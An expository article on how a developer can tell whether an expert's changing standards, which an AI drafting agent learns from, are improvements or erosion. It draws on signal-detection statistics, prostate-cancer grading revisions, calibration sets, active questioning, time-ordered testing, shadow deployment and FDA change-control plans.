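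The lawyer's earlier and later selves disagree less than their verdicts suggest. Her first-year self signed clauses without a data-breach exception because the law was different, and would have demanded one if told about the ruling. Carroll and colleagues consider it reasonable not to count such a change of belief as a change in what the person wants. The case of the notice periods is similar, because her December self never decided that they don't matter.

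The drop in the cap from 110% to 105% is harder to judge. She now says 105%, but without the agent she would say 110%. If she returns to 110% on learning that the drafts influenced her, the agent should use 110%. If she still prefers 105%, that should count too, though less than it would have before she spent months signing off on the lower figure.

The privileged objective comes closest to this reasoning, because it is based on what the lawyer would want if she were rested and informed. Philosophers have described more demanding versions, such as an impartial ideal observer who knows everything. Carroll and colleagues point out that nobody can reach that state, so there is no such person to consult. A developer can only approximate it by asking the lawyer at a good moment and showing her the right facts, and choosing those facts requires a judgment about what matters.

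Another option is to follow the profession's standards. That would protect patients from the consultant who uses only gloves. But professions also drift, and Vaughan describes a group whose members agreed with one another. Nikolic suggests that a profession might get worse because clinicians who feel answerable for bad outcomes burn out, leave or go numb, while those who feel little stay and gain the authority to set the norms. Nobody has yet tested this hypothesis. A more ordinary problem is delay. The lawyer changed her practice on the day of the ruling, whereas a professional guideline might take a year.

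### How far to defer to the expert

The lawyer has to answer for the contracts, and she knows things that the record leaves out. In the earlier example, she returned apparently faultless clauses because the client was a hospital, and a developer who overruled her would have been wrong. Overruling her can also obstruct improvement. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. An agent that treats every departure from the first year as a mistake would prevent legitimate changes.

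People whose standards have eroded often notice it later than those around them. Wiig and colleagues describe the children's heart surgery unit at Bristol in England, where 30 to 35 children died between 1991 and 1995. Whistleblowers raised concerns, but nobody acted on them. Surgeons without insight into their own performance kept operating, and data that contradicted their view were discarded. Deferring to their judgment would have meant accepting the eroded standards.

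Professional standards also differ from personal tastes in whom they protect. Alice mainly affects her own health when she orders the fast food she once told her assistant to refuse, but the company bears the loss when the lawyer stops reading notice periods. Respect for autonomy is therefore a weaker reason to follow the lawyer than to follow Alice, and the company should have a say.

Deferring to the expert makes most sense when she has announced a change and given a reason that others can examine, and least sense when a check has lapsed without comment. In the second case, the agent can keep pointing out short notice periods and leave the decision to her, which takes a few seconds per clause and may save a claim. If it warned her about every habit she had ever dropped, she would soon stop reading the warnings, so it should keep them for checks where a miss does serious harm and is slow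 to show.

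## Tests of whether a changed standard is better or worse

The evidence on whether a new standard is better than the old one comes partly from how the change came about and partly from comparing how the two perform. Several common comparisons can make a worse standard look better.

### Later outcomes

The most direct evidence is what happens after the standard changes. If the company loses claims because the lawyer stopped checking notice periods, her shortcut was a mistake. To use this evidence, the developer has to link each loss to a clause and to her verdict on it, then wait for enough losses to compare.

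The wait can last years. In the earlier example, leaving the notice period unchecked loses the company a claim in one contract out of 200. About 600 contracts have to pass without a loss before the odds that the shortcut is harmless rise by a factor of 20, because 0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. If 100 contracts a year have short notice periods, that takes six years, plus the time for claims to arise.

Outcomes are also better evidence that the lawyer has become too lenient than that she has become too strict. The company eventually finds out whether a clause she signed does harm, but when she returns a clause, the supplier usually rewrites it and nobody learns what the original would have done.

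Following up only some cases can distort the results further. *Predictors of ISUP Grade Group Discrepancies Between Biopsy and Radical Prostatectomy* compares the grade of a needle biopsy, which samples a small part of the prostate, with the grade of the whole organ after surgery. Of 36 men with the lowest biopsy grade, 25 (69%) had a higher grade in the whole organ. But Gordetsky and Epstein (2016), in *Grading of prostatic adenocarcinoma*, put the share of lowest-grade biopsies that miss a higher-grade cancer at about 20%. One likely reason for the gap is that doctors can monitor most men with the lowest grade instead of operating, so those who have surgery may have other worrying results. A pathologist judged only on the men who had surgery would seem far too lenient.

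### Cases with known answers

If somebody has already established which clauses are faulty, the developer doesn't have to wait. Suppose the lawyer starts by sending back 90% of faulty clauses and 20% of sound ones:

d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.20) = 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12

c = −(1.28 − 0.84)/2 = −0.22

Her hit rate then falls to 80%. What this means depends on her false alarms:

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Faults missed per 100 clauses | Sound clauses returned per 100 |
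|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 | 2 | 16 |
| Threshold moves | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 4 | 8 |
| Discrimination falls | 80% | 25% | 1.52 | −0.08 | 4 | 20 |

The last two columns assume that 20 of every 100 clauses are faulty. If she moves to catching 80% of faulty clauses and returning 25% of sound ones, she is worse on both counts, and the only possible benefit is that she saves time. If she moves to 80% and 10%, she misses two more faults per 100 clauses but returns eight fewer sound ones. That is an improvement if a missed fault does less harm than four needless returns, and a change for the worse if it does more. How much a missed fault harms the company and how much risk the company should accept are questions of value, and her verdicts contain no information about them.

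The best threshold for given costs follows from a formula in *Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, a study of monkeys. With p for the share of faulty clauses, A for the cost of a needless return and M for the cost of a missed fault, it becomes

c = ln[((1 − p)/p) × (A/M)]/d′

At p = 0.2, her old threshold is best if a missed fault is as bad as about 6.4 needless returns, and her new threshold is best if it is as bad as about 2.5. Research often leaves out how bad each kind of error is. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, observe that work on cancer detection concentrates on how ambiguous the signs are and pays little attention to how much the consequences vary. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020) models both skill and payoffs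 for physicians who treat suspected urinary infections. Skill is how little noise there is in a physician's reading of the patient, and payoffs vary separately.

A threshold can move for a bad reason even when discrimination stays steady. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, people used a recognition system to help decide whether two photographs showed the same person. When the system showed its final decision instead of a similarity score, people were more inclined to answer "match", although their discrimination (d′) was about the same. They became less accurate on pairs that did not match, and at a border that mistake lets someone travel on another person's passport.

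The test needs a current answer key, since an old one can make the lawyer's response to the court ruling look like a loss of skill. The developer also needs about 190 faulty and 190 sound clauses in each period to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the fall in d′ from 2.12 to 1.52, or somewhat fewer if the lawyer judges the same clauses both times.

A very low false-alarm rate causes a different problem, which *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes in research on sustained attention. Suppose the lawyer returns none of 100 sound clauses before or after the change, while her hit rate falls from 90% to 80%. With the zero rate replaced, as usual, by 0.5/n, d′ drops from 3.86 to 3.42 even if she has only raised her threshold, because her false-alarm rate can't fall below zero. The test set should therefore include enough nearly faulty clauses to produce some false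 alarms.

### Independent peers

When nobody knows the right answers, the developer can show the same clauses to other lawyers, without her verdicts, and see whether they side with her old standard or her new one. If three lawyers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 90%

of the time. But experts' mistakes are seldom independent, because a misleading case tends to mislead everyone. *Reassessing Accuracy Rates of Median Decisions* (2017) examines a procedure in which three specially trained radiologists read chest X-rays for asbestosis without seeing one another's answers, and the majority decides. An earlier analysis had assumed that, given whether the disease was present, one reader's mistake told you nothing about another's. The paper argues for a weaker assumption, under which the readers are interchangeable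 but their mistakes may be related. If the three lawyers went on the same training course, and for that reason always give the same answer in half the cases, their majority is right only 85% of the time. Using the same drafting agent could have a similar effect.

Peers also agree least on borderline cases, where a shift in threshold shows most. Semsarian and colleagues report a study in which 11 specialists in prostate pathology had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.76 on textbook examples and 0.27 on a set chosen to be difficult. In another study they review, ten pathologists graded 104 cases, and the share each put in the lowest category ranged from 18.5% to 68.4%. A pathologist's standard could shift a long way within that range and still agree with some colleague's.

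Training can make peers agree more, but their agreement doesn't show that they are right. In a Welsh study that the review also covers, a teaching session raised 24 pathologists' agreement with a panel of specialists on low-grade cancers from 65% to 77%. That is useful if the panel is right. But peers who have all learned the old rule will outvote the first expert to improve on it. For example, if the lawyer reads the ruling a week before her colleagues do, the peer test will count her improvement as an error.

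### Published guidelines

A guideline is easier to consult than a panel of peers, but it has to cover the case and be up to date. Prostate cancer grading shows that guidelines often do neither. Pathologists number the cancer's growth patterns from 1 to 5, in order of increasing danger, and add two of these numbers to get the Gleason score. In 2005, a conference of the International Society of Urological Pathology made the first major revision of the system. It moved most sieve-like glands, and fused or poorly formed ones, from pattern 3 to pattern 4.

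The method for scoring a biopsy also changed. The original method added the two most common patterns, while the revised one adds the most common and the highest. Gordetsky and Epstein give the example of a biopsy that is 60% pattern 3, 35% pattern 4 and 5% pattern 5. Its score would be 3 + 4 = 7 under the original method but is 3 + 5 = 8 under the revised one. For many treatment decisions, a 7 is intermediate risk and an 8 is high risk.

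The 2005 conference reached no agreement on how to grade two less common kinds of prostate cancer. One has glands that resemble the kidney's filtering units. A 2009 study linked 84% of these cases to pattern 4 or higher, and a 2014 conference assigned them to pattern 4. The other produces a lot of mucus, and some pathologists had proposed grading all of it as pattern 4. The 2014 conference rejected this proposal because two later studies had found this kind no more aggressive than ordinary prostate cancer. If one pathologist had started grading the first kind as pattern 4 in 2008, and another had started grading the second kind that way, the guideline would have given no reason to prefer either change, but later evidence supported only the first.

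Guidelines can also reverse. In 2014, the International Society of Urological Pathology recommended leaving intraductal carcinoma, a cancer growing inside the prostate's ducts, out of the grade. According to *The 2019 International Society of Urological Pathology (ISUP) Consensus Conference* (2020), the society agreed in 2019 to include it. A pathologist who started including it in 2016 would have departed from the guideline for three years and followed it afterwards. Departing from a guideline is therefore a good reason to ask the expert why, but weak evidence that the expert's standard has eroded.

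### When every group improves and nobody benefits

Prostate cancer grades were rising before the 2005 revision. In 2002–2004, Albertsen and colleagues had a specialist reread biopsies from 1,858 men diagnosed in 1990–1992, without seeing the original scores. Semsarian and colleagues report that of the 454 biopsies that originally scored 6, 38% went up and 5% went down. The average score across all the men rose from 5.95 to 6.8. The rereading is evidence about the profession, unlike the small study in which two pathologists regraded their own slides.

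Albertsen and colleagues then calculated the grade-adjusted death rate from prostate cancer with each set of scores, using the same men and the same deaths. The rate was 2.08 deaths per 100 person-years with the original scores and 1.50 with the new ones, or 28% lower.

The explanation is the *Will Rogers phenomenon*, which takes its name from an American comedian's joke about migrants who raised the average intelligence of both the state they left and the state they moved to. Suppose 100 men have a low grade and 100 a high grade. Twenty of the low-grade men are borderline, and four of those 20 will die. A pathologist now moves all 20 up to the high grade:

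| | Before: men | Before: deaths | After: men | After: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low grade | 100 | 8 (8%) | 80 | 4 (5%) |
| High grade | 100 | 40 (40%) | 120 | 44 (37%) |
| All men | 200 | 48 (24%) | 200 | 48 (24%) |

The borderline men had a worse outlook than the rest of the low-grade group but a better one than the high-grade group. Moving them to the high-grade group improves the results in both groups, though no patient does better. In this example, the grades even become slightly worse at separating the men who died from those who survived. In a random pair of one man who died and one who survived, the man who died has the higher grade 72% of the time before the change and 71% after it, counting equal grades as half.

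Feinstein, Sosin and Wells (1985), in *The Will Rogers phenomenon*, found the effect in real patients. Within each stage of lung cancer, people first treated in 1977 survived longer than people treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964. New scans had revealed spread that doctors would have missed before, which moved many of the later patients into a worse stage. When the researchers grouped patients by symptoms, which the scans could not change, the two cohorts had similar survival.

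The lawyer's record could mislead in the same way. If she labels clauses as low or high risk and starts labeling borderline ones high instead of low, the loss rate can fall for both labels even though the company's total losses have not fallen. Applying the old and new standards to the same cases avoids this problem. In Urology Times' *Decade long Gleason shift may influence study conclusions*, Albertsen similarly advises anyone who compares new patients with old records to have the old slides reread, because "the yardstick has changed".

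### Comparing old and revised grades on the same patients

In *Clinical Validation of the 2005 ISUP Gleason Grading System*, Faraj, Bezerra and colleagues (2016) compared how well original and revised scores predicted metastasis, the spread of prostate cancer to other parts of the body. Specialists who didn't know what had happened to the patients used the 2005 criteria to regrade tissue from 333 men whose prostates had been removed between 1992 and 2010.

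They measured this with the concordance index, which is roughly the share of patient pairs in which the patient whose cancer spread sooner had the higher score. Random scores would give about 0.5. Five years after surgery, the index was 0.70 for the original scores (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.80) and 0.80 for the revised ones (0.72 to 0.88). The Will Rogers phenomenon can't explain this result, because moving borderline patients up raises the index only if the new scores rank patients better.

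The score changed for only 57 of the 333 men, but the changes were associated with whether the cancer spread. It spread within five years in 8.4% of men whose score stayed the same, 24.5% of those whose score rose by one point and 44.4% of those whose score rose by two. It spread in none of those whose score fell.

The study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the criteria. General pathologists had done some of the original grading, and Faraj and colleagues acknowledge that rereading by specialists probably explains part of the gain. It would have helped if the same specialists had graded every specimen by both sets of criteria. Research on recurrence, which doctors can detect from a blood marker before any spread is visible, gives the revised criteria some support. *Prognostic Histopathological and Molecular Markers on Prostate Cancer Needle-Biopsies* reviews several studies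 in which the revised biopsy score predicted recurrence, including one where it did so better than the classic score. Recurrence appears sooner than metastasis, so it provides a quicker test, but a weaker one because it matters less to the patient.

Even if a grade predicts outcomes better, someone still has to decide at what grade to start treatment. A man whose score rises from 6 to 7 may have surgery instead of monitoring, and surgery can cause incontinence and erectile dysfunction. In the studies Semsarian and colleagues review, between 0% and 6% of monitored men had died of prostate cancer after 15 years. Deciding whether avoiding some of those deaths justifies operating on many more men is the same kind of judgment as deciding how many needless returns to accept to avoid missing one fault.

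### Calibration sets

Examination boards can't wait for outcomes, so they rely on benchmark essays with agreed scores. Before live marking, markers score some of these essays, called a *calibration set*, to show that they understand the criteria. In *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019) studied 46 experienced markers of an American graduate admissions test, who each scored up to 630 essays. The effect of calibrating on the first day lasted at least three scoring days, so daily calibration may be unnecessary. The mix of scores in the study differed slightly from that in live marking.

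A fixed set measures distance from the standard that produced its answers, so it counts any improvement on that standard as an error. Suppose the lawyer has a calibration set of 50 clauses with answers from her first year. Ten have only a low cap, ten have only a short notice period, 15 lack only the data-breach exception and 15 have nothing wrong. Using the return rates from the first section, her expected agreement with the answers is:

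| | All 50 clauses | Without the 15 that the ruling affects |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 82% | 79% |
| After the ruling | 59% | 79% |
| Busy season | 47% | 62% |

With a pass mark of 75%, she fails the full set because she follows the court's ruling. A developer who then retrained the agent on the old answers would teach it the old law. Without the 15 affected clauses, she passes after the ruling and fails only when she stops checking notice periods, which is the lapse the test is meant to detect.

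A clause can be removed only for a reason other than her failing it. If she could drop any clause whose answer she no longer agreed with, the notice-period clauses would disappear in December and she would pass. A dated ruling is a good reason because other people can check it. Correcting the 15 answers, and recording the date and the reason, is better still because the set then also tests whether she applies the new rule. An examination board has the authority to make this correction, but when a lone expert's own past verdicts supplied the answers, somebody else may have to approve it.

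### Workload and effort

The developer can easily check the circumstances in which a change appears, given the time of each verdict and a measure of workload, such as the number of clauses waiting. If the lawyer returns 73% of clauses with short notice periods in quiet weeks and 12% in busy ones, workload is probably the cause. If her returns fall every afternoon and recover every morning, tiredness is more likely. The developer has to compare similar clauses, because year-end contracts may differ from the rest.

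A change in standards that saves the expert effort is a warning sign, though good changes can save effort too. A stricter standard is sometimes the easier option. For example, a tired lawyer might return every clause with unfamiliar wording because that takes less time than working out what it means. The amount of work a change saves is therefore a better clue than whether it made her stricter or more lenient, and the developer can estimate the work saved from how long she spends on each clause.

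### When outcomes are late or never arrive

For most of the lawyer's verdicts, no outcome will show whether she was right. An agent can still combine the other evidence, as long as it doesn't count the same evidence twice. Suppose it starts with even odds that dropping the notice-period check is erosion, that a change confined to busy weeks is four times as likely if it is erosion, and that each peer who would have kept the check triples the odds of erosion. With three such peers, the odds become 4 × 3³ = 108 to 1 if their views are independent. If they all learned the check on the same course, they may count as little more than one peer, and the odds are closer to 12 to 1. Because the multipliers are guesses, the agent can fairly conclude only that the change is probably erosion.

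The agent can be more confident that a change is for the worse when the expert becomes less able to tell faulty clauses from sound ones, as measured on clauses whose answers nobody disputes. This holds however serious the company considers a missed fault. A change is probably an improvement if it adds work, applies in quiet and busy weeks alike, and follows a published ruling, even if peers have not yet adopted it and guidelines do not yet include it.

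If only the threshold has moved, the agent can't tell whether the new standard is better, however many verdicts it has. But with a set of clauses whose answers are known, it can work out the trade-off each threshold implies between missed faults and needless returns. In the signal-detection example, the lawyer used to act as if a missed fault were as bad as 6.4 needless returns, and now she acts as if it were as bad as 2.5. She and the company can judge which figure is closer to the truth without waiting for a claim to fail.

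## Asking the expert and putting a revised model into use

When a drift detector raises an alarm, the developer can fit a revised model to the lawyer's recent corrections. The developer can't use the same corrections to confirm the model, because a model nearly always fits the cases that produced it. The agent needs new verdicts from the lawyer, who can supply some of them in her ordinary work. Until it has them, the agent can keep drafting with the old model, except on clauses where the two models disagree, which it can leave for her to decide without a recommendation.

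### Choosing a case on which the models disagree

Take a clause that lacks only the data-breach exception. The old model gives a 20% chance that she will return it, and the revised model gives 90%. If she returns it, the odds in favour of the revised model rise by a factor of

0.90/0.20 = 4.5

If she signs it, they fall by a factor of 0.80/0.10 = 8. Three independent returns multiply the odds by 4.5³, or about 91.

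The developer should start with modest odds for the revised model, such as 1 to 3, because even the best detectors gave mostly false alarms when change was gradual. Three returns then raise those odds to about 30 to 1.

The developer can also work out how useful a question will be before asking it. Let p and q be the two models' chances of a return, and let U(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x), which measures uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome in bits. If the models start with even odds, the expected gain from one verdict is

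U((p + q)/2) − (U(p) + U(q))/2

| Clause | Old model | Revised model | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data-breach exception, nothing else | 20% | 90% | 0.40 bits |
| Low cap and no data-breach exception | 75% | 98% | 0.09 bits |
| Unfamiliar wording | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

Both models are least certain about the last clause, so a program that selected the most uncertain case would ask her about that clause. Her answer would give either model information about unfamiliar wording, but it would not help determine which model is right.

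*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) uses expected information in this way to choose which robot movements a person should compare, because a single comparison reveals little. With more than two candidate models, the developer can look for cases where predictions differ across the whole group. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (2025) estimates uncertainty from a set of differently weighted models, an idea it credits to 1992 work on "query by committee".

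The factor of 91 holds only if the three answers are independent, and verdicts on three near-copies of one clause would not be. The calculation also assumes that one of the two models is right. If she has become stricter about everything, she will return the test clauses and the odds will wrongly favour the revised model. The developer can check for this by including a few clauses that both models predict she will sign.

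The record may not contain a clause that isolates the right feature. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) allows questions about newly constructed items as well as items from a fixed collection. The developer could take a real clause and delete its data-breach exception, though the expert may judge the edited clause less carefully if she knows that no contract depends on it.

### When the answer can expire

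Much of the research on choosing questions assumes that the answers stay true. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026) gives each user one fixed set of preferences and leaves changing ones to future work. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) allows five questions and never asks about the same criterion twice. That suits a new user, but a developer who suspects drift has to ask the expert about the same criterion again. Bıyık handles changing preferences with a hierarchy of comparison questions and a learned model of how they change.

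A question also has to save the expert more time than it takes to answer. Suppose the lawyer spends two minutes answering, and her answer saves her ten seconds on each later clause it affects. She recovers the two minutes after 12 such clauses, which takes about two weeks for the data-breach exception but more than a year for foreign-currency caps. An agent that counted only the time saved on the current clause would ask neither question.

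*Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) proves this point in general and proposes weighting each question's benefit by how often the agent will reuse the answer. In its benchmark of 16 kinds of web task, many preferences were worth asking about only because the answers could be reused, and methods that valued only the current task rarely learned them. Drift lowers the expected reuse, since the lawyer may change her mind before the 12th clause arrives. The foreign-currency question may still be worth asking, because signing one bad clause could cost the company far more than two minutes of her time would.

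### How wording can produce the answer

The agent might ask, "Now that the court has ruled, should I return clauses without a data-breach exception?" Because the question includes a reason to say yes, she might agree even if she had never applied the ruling in her work. If she would say yes 95% of the time when her standard has changed and 70% of the time when it hasn't, a yes multiplies the odds of a change by only 0.95/0.70 ≈ 1.4, while her verdict on a well-chosen clause multiplies them by 4.5.

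Asking "Do you still check notice periods?" reminds the expert to check them, and she may sincerely say yes and start again that afternoon. The reminder is useful, but her answer reveals little about what she did last week. The developer should therefore collect verdicts first, through hidden repeats or cases without a draft, and ask about the habit afterwards.

She may also have no settled view until the agent asks for one, like some of the people whose ratings Ghafouri and colleagues examined. If she forms a view on the spot, she may no longer hold it by the next contract.

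"Would you sign this clause or return it?" is a safer wording, as long as the agent hides its own recommendation and the expert's earlier verdict. If the developer has to ask about a general practice, it helps to ask on one day whether she still requires an exception and on another whether she has stopped requiring it. If she says yes to both, she is probably just agreeing with whatever she is asked.

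### A verdict, a reason or a rule

| Question | What the expert has to do | What the agent learns | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Read one clause and decide | Her standard for that clause | It may not reveal which feature mattered |
| Reason | Name what decided it | Which weight to change | She may invent the reason afterwards |
| General rule | Think about clauses she can't see | How to treat many clauses | She may make it too broad or too narrow |

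Giving a verdict adds almost no work if the agent picks clauses the expert would have reviewed anyway. Giving a reason takes another sentence or two, and is easiest while she is making the correction. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard from the company Brightbeam AI, provides for this by storing each human edit as a structured record of what changed, with a rationale and tags.

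A general rule takes the expert the most thought. Before stating "Always require a data-breach exception", the expert has to consider suppliers who hold no customer data and contracts under another country's law. But one good rule can settle 25 clauses a month.

The best order of questions depends on what the agent already knows. In *ADAPT* (2025), a model trained to ask questions began with general ones, then asked about details, such as which nuts a user wanted on their cereal. The models it was compared with stopped after three or four similar questions. Starting broadly makes sense with a new user. When the agent suspects one particular change, it should first ask the expert for verdicts on a few clauses, then ask for a reason if those verdicts contradict the old model. Finally, it can draft a rule for her to confirm.

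### Testing in time order

Developers commonly test a model by setting aside a random share of the record, training on the rest and counting correct predictions. This test can favour the wrong model when the expert's standard is changing.

Take the earlier example of the lawyer's record four months after the ruling, with 300 old clauses that lack only the data-breach exception (12% returned) and 100 new ones (88% returned). Suppose the old model always recommends signing such clauses and the revised model always recommends returning them. Their expected accuracy is:

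| Model | Random fifth of the record | Latest fifth of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 69% | 12% |
| Revised | 31% | 88% |

Three quarters of the random test cases come from before the ruling, so the test favors an out-of-date model. The latest fifth contains only clauses from after the ruling, like those the agent will meet next.

A random split is also lenient, like PsyTrack's cross-validation, because the model can learn from verdicts given after the ones it predicts. In *evaluation in time order*, the developer trains the model only on earlier cases and tests it on later ones.

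One cut-off date isn't enough, because if the latest test cases all come from December, a model that ignores notice periods will score best. The developer can instead train on everything up to June and test on July, then train on everything up to July and test on August, and so on. The monthly scores also show how quickly each method caught up after the ruling, but they are noisy. A model that gets 22 of a month's 25 relevant clauses right has an accuracy of 88%, with a 95% confidence interval from 69% to 97%.

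All drafts of one clause from the same negotiation should go on the same side of the cut-off, because a near-copy of a test draft in the training data makes the test too easy.

### Running the revised model beside the old one

In *shadow mode*, the revised model processes live clauses, but the lawyer sees only the old model's drafts. Shahid and colleagues distinguish shadow, trial and production modes so that an organisation can evaluate an agent before its output has real effects.

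Shadow mode is safe, but it favours the old model because the old drafts influence the expert's verdicts. In the earlier example, she returns 88% of clauses that lack only the data-breach exception when she hasn't seen the old drafts, and 44% when she has. On those clauses, the old model would match 56% of her verdicts and the revised model 44%, so the developer would wrongly conclude that the old model was better. The developer can avoid this problem by collecting her verdicts before she sees a draft.

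In the next stage, the developer can assign each clause at random to one of the two models and show the expert that model's draft. If she defers equally often to both, she will overrule the old model on 44% of these clauses and the revised one on 6%. Over two months, with about 25 clauses for each model, she would make about 11 corrections to the old model's drafts and one or two to the revised model's.

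A two-month trial is too long when the model in use still recommends sign-off on clauses that a court ruling has made risky. If the expert has confirmed a change and the reason for it is public, the developer can add a rule for that change immediately and test only the rest of the revised model in the longer trial.

### Old cases that still hold, and a way back

A revised model can learn the expert's ruling but get worse at other cases. Before release, the developer should test it on a *retained set* of old cases whose answers are still valid, including rare ones such as foreign-currency caps. These cases must stay out of the training data, or the test will only show whether the model memorized them. Like a calibration set, the retained set must be corrected when a ruling changes its answers.

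A small test set can miss a small drop in accuracy. If the revised model gets all ten foreign-currency clauses right, its true failure rate on such clauses could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. But ten clauses would almost certainly reveal a model that had lost the rule altogether.

Each version of the model needs a date, a note of the last case in its training data, the reason for the change, its test results and the name of whoever approved it. Each draft should carry the version number of the model that wrote it, so that someone who finds a bad clause next year can trace it to that version. Shahid and colleagues' protocol includes snapshots, rollback and a log that participants can add to but not rewrite.

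The developer should decide in advance what would trigger a return to the old version, such as ten or more corrections in the first 50 clauses. If the lawyer corrects the new model 10% of the time, chance alone would trigger a return about 2% of the time. If she corrects it 25% of the time, the probability of a return is 84%.

Going back to the earlier model can restore old mistakes. If the revised model handles data breaches correctly but misjudges caps, going back completely would restore about 25 wrong recommendations a month. With fitted weights or written rules, the developer can keep the change for data breaches and undo the rest. A fine-tuned language model has no separate part to keep, so the developer would have to go back to the earlier model and give it the new rule as text. The developer should keep the corrections collected since the release in the record, because they are evidence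 about the lawyer's standard whichever model is in use.

### Specifying updates in advance

Makers of medical AI face a similar problem under regulation. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the manufacturer describe certain changes in the original submission. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes later without another submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts, which the developer could adapt voluntarily for the lawyer's agent:

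| Part | What it contains | A version for the lawyer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes planned | Weights on listed features may change, and the lowest cap may move between 90% and 120% |
| Modification protocol | Methods for data, retraining, testing and release, with pass marks set beforehand | Beat the old model on the latest two months, pass the retained set, then run in shadow mode |
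| Impact assessment | Benefits, risks and ways to reduce the risks | A wrongly signed clause does the most harm, so the lawyer reads a sample of those the agent would sign |

The plan also restricts the manufacturer. The previous version of the guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), warns that departing from an authorised plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or an injunction. It also recommends telling users that the device has a plan and that updates may change how it performs.

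One manufacturer used such a plan to update Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing. Before release, the developers also had to confirm that the new version was not inferior to the original in patient subgroups.

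Fibresolve's targets stayed the same while the software changed. For the lawyer's agent, the right answers can change too, so a plan also has to specify who may revise the test cases and on what evidence.

A plan also can't cover a change that nobody foresaw. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses a European proposal to adopt such plans, points out that developers of innovative AI often can't anticipate the changes they will need. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that the American plans don't give general permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. The developer of the lawyer's model could authorise changes to existing weights in advance, but a new feature should need separate approval.

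The August 2025 guidance for AI-enabled devices is final and current, but not legally binding. Guidance on generative AI devices is at an earlier stage. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, sought comments until October 19 and sets no policy. It lists shadow deployment among the ways to confirm that a device works in practice, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027 include draft guidance on generative AI and final guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their lifecycle.
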